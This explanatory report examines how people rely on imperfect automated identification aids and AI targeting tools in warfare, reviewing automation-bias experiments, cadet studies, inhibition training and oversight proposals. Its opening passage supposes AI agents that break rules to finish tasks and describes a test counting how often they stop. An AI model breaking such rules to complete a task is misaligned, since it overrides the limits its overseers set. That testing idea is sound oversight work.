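Microsoft's code of conduct for AI models is still a draft, and the company says it is not yet using it in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. It does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, and Microsoft describes it as a goal, not a guarantee of how its models perform today.

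Hennis advises companies to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, since a buyer can't rely on a control it can't verify. Some clauses are specific enough to test. A buyer could set up a copy of its own systems, where nothing real can be damaged, give an agent 100 tasks there that it can't finish without breaking a rule, and count how often the agent stops and says so.

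## Experiments on how people use imperfect identification aids

Counting how often an agent stops at a rule tests only the agent, but most safeguards also depend on a trained person who checks what it proposes. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them identification aids that are sometimes wrong. Unlike accident investigators, the researchers know the right answer every time and can compare people who received different advice. However, most of the experiments were small, and few involved real weapons.

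### What a soldier should make of "unknown"

A rifle-mounted identification aid works like IFF for infantry. It sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If the aid receives no reply, it shows "unknown".

How a soldier should respond to an "unknown" reading depends on what share of the people the soldier meets are enemies. Suppose friends' transponders fail to answer 10 percent of the time and enemies never answer. If half the people are enemies, an "unknown" is an enemy 91 percent of the time. If only a tenth are, the figure falls to 53 percent. When hitting a friend does twice as much harm as sparing an enemy, the soldier should shoot only if the chance of an enemy is above 67 percent, which means shooting in the first setting and holding fire in the second.

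Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people make this adjustment better if they know how reliable the aid is. Twenty-four participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants what it was.

They measured reliance through response bias, a person's general readiness to shoot, which is separate from skill at telling friends from enemies. If h is the share of enemies a person shoots and f is the share of friends, the usual formulas are

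skill = z(h) − z(f)

bias = −½ × (z(h) + z(f)),

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. A higher bias means more caution. Someone who shoots 84 percent of enemies and 16 percent of friends has a skill of 2 and a bias of 0. Someone who shoots 50 percent of enemies and 2 percent of friends is just as skilled but has a bias of 1.

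Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out, though 24 participants are too few to show how much telling people helps. The researchers knew the correct figure, while the crew of the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing. A reliability figure measured on a training range could also mislead soldiers in a battle with a different mix of friends and enemies.

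*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an older experiment that came closer to combat. Twelve American military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light, using rifles with an identification aid that was 100 or 60 percent reliable. The paper reports that both visibility and reliability had statistically significant effects. Bad visibility is a difficult case for any aid because it makes soldiers need the aid more while making it harder for them to check whether the aid is right.

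### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report a much larger experiment, which they ran in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

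Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people learn what a technology can do before they learn where it fails.

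The pattern is plausible but the effect is small, and the factors in the main statistical model together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in switching. Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because a person who is practically guessing has a good reason to take a teammate's advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

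Skilled participants were also less likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Operators who can identify aircraft unaided are probably less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but they may also reject advice that would correct a mistake.

### West Point cadets

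A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, took part in the same experiment in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The first row of the table covers practice, and the other rows give results for the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

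| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a human check. It suggests that cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and members of the public more than one time in six.

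The last row probably overstates how often cadets rejected good advice, which it puts at nearly half the time. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about four-ninths of them (524) should have included AI advice. The published percentages cover 516 rounds, close to that total, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's own answer.

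Rejecting a correct identification can be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training that only teaches crews to doubt the machine could make such mistakes more common.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an aid as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues treat the effect of the description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right half the time whatever the description, so it was no better than chance. The result shows that cadets listen to claims about testing, which is good if the claims are true but could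 allow a supplier who exaggerates to mislead operators like these.

It is also unclear whether military training explains the cadets' advantage. Nobody was randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The cadets were also much better at the task, though their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI had no significant effect in that analysis, which makes AI lessons a less convincing explanation. In a better test, researchers would teach half of a class about AI errors before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

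### Showing uncertainty and planting errors

An aid can also report a confidence level with each answer. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) describes an experiment in which 41 people looked for targets with an imperfect aid that reported 75, 50 or 25 percent confidence. The study also varied whether the aid was an expert or a novice. Participants were more willing to follow an expert aid that reported high confidence.

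People seem to use a confidence figure, but it helps only if it is accurate. An aid as overconfident as the experimental Air Force program described earlier would make its operators worse at identification. Before fielding a confidence display, testers should collect the cases in which it reported 90 percent confidence and check that about nine in ten were correct.

A display could also give the operator something to check, such as the time of the last IFF test. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

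A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who handles 20 alarms a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 alarms will see an error about every 50 days, and by then may no longer be checking carefully.

Instructors can make errors more frequent by planting them in a simulator. If one alarm in 20 is false, the same operator will see one a day. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Operators who get used to so many errors may reject genuine alarms in combat, so the exercises should also penalise them for missing attacks. The cadet experiment doesn't show whether such practice works, because participants received feedback only in the practice rounds, when the aid gave no advice, and so had no chance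 to learn from its mistakes.

### Practising not to shoot

The Army and the Navy both responded to their shootdowns partly with more training. One option for infantry is to train response inhibition, the ability to stop an action one is about to take. In a typical exercise, people press a key quickly for most signals but hold back for a few.

Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) tested this approach in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*. According to Labroots' *Training can keep cops from trigger errors*, 88 young adults played a Nintendo Wii game that required them to shoot armed people and spare unarmed civilians. Some then had three one-hour sessions of inhibition training (Association for Psychological Science, *Itchy Trigger Finger?*), while a comparison group practised searching for objects in pictures.

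The Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that participants tended to shoot fewer civilians after the inhibition training, while the search training made no difference. Those with more symptoms of attention deficit disorder improved most after the inhibition training. The comparison group strengthens the result, because an improvement due only to extra attention or another turn at the game should have appeared in both groups.

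However, this training addresses a narrower problem than fratricide. In the game, anyone with a weapon was a target, but friendly soldiers carry weapons too. Inhibition can help a soldier who realises at the last moment that the figure ahead is a friend. It would not have helped the pilots who shot down the Black Hawks, because they were sure of their target.

It is also unclear how well the benefit lasts, which the researchers still hoped to find out when Duke Today reported on their work in 2015. In a different shooting simulation, practice gave undergraduates benefits that were later "completely erased" (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). The researchers suggested studying training that matches the conditions of the test. *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) made the related criticism that earlier studies had used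 untrained people, simulated weapons or both, and moved the research to live-fire exercises.

### What a simulated task leaves out

Survey participants are in no danger of being killed if they hesitate or of killing a friend if they choose wrongly. In combat, fear might make people accept the machine's answer hastily, or shoot before reading it. The experiments can't show which, because nobody can ethically recreate that danger. In earlier exercises, air-defence gunners became more likely to judge aircraft hostile after an attack, so results from calm participants probably understate some errors.

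The surveys also tested people alone. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests reveal little about AI in settings with time pressure and a chain of command. Rank matters because a junior operator may doubt the computer but hesitate to contradict an officer who has accepted its answer. On the Gettysburg, investigators found that nobody had spoken up firmly enough to stop the mistake. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, and point out that standing procedures could require people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Someone who followed such a procedure would not be showing personal bias.

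The aircraft experiments measured only how people responded to advice, but automation bias also includes failing to act because a machine gave no warning. At Tower 22, a drone appeared on the crew's screen and no one assessed it. Participants can't make that mistake in an experiment that shows them every target and requires an answer.

### Warnings that approval may not keep up

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that on 16 September 2026 witnesses told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its witnesses worked mainly on human rights, policy and ethics, so their warning is better evidence of concern about oversight than of how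 often operators miss errors.

The pace of the war with Iran explains the concern. Just Security reported in July that the United States had selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours, which seven posts staffed around the clock could cover in a day. For planned strikes, the shortage of time is therefore partly a result of staffing decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checks can't use the shortage as a legal excuse.

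Armies also adopt this software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 presumably did work that software does better, but some might have noticed a wrong target.

Supporters of the technology argue that it strengthens human judgment. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that engineers had built Maven around how people make decisions when they have too much data. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Software that sorts the data quickly could leave people more time for doubtful cases. Whether it did so in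 Iran depends on how commanders used the time saved, which we can't tell from figures for speed and numbers of users. It would be more informative to know how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, and how many of those rejections were correct.

### The price of caution

The two shooters described earlier have equal skill but different bias. For every 100 friends and 100 enemies each meets, the cautious one hits about 14 fewer friends but spares 34 more enemies. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, caution is worthwhile if hitting a friend does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as sparing an enemy. If enemies outnumber friends nine to one, hitting a friend must do more than about 23 times as much harm for caution to be worthwhile.

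Better information can avoid much of this trade-off. If a shooter's skill rises from 2 to 3, the shooter can hit 84 percent of enemies and only 2 percent of friends. A second source of evidence is therefore more valuable than a general instruction to be careful. Getting that evidence often takes time, however, and a delay that matters little against a parked truck can be fatal when a missile is a minute away.

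A bill in the House of Representatives would require this kind of evidence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that, for five years after the bill became law, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Such a source would be less likely to repeat the model's mistake, though it could still share an outdated map or a wrong report. The bill exempts missile defence, where a missile might arrive before the check was finished, so the requirement would not apply to the kind of work Patriot crews were doing when they shot down two friendly jets.
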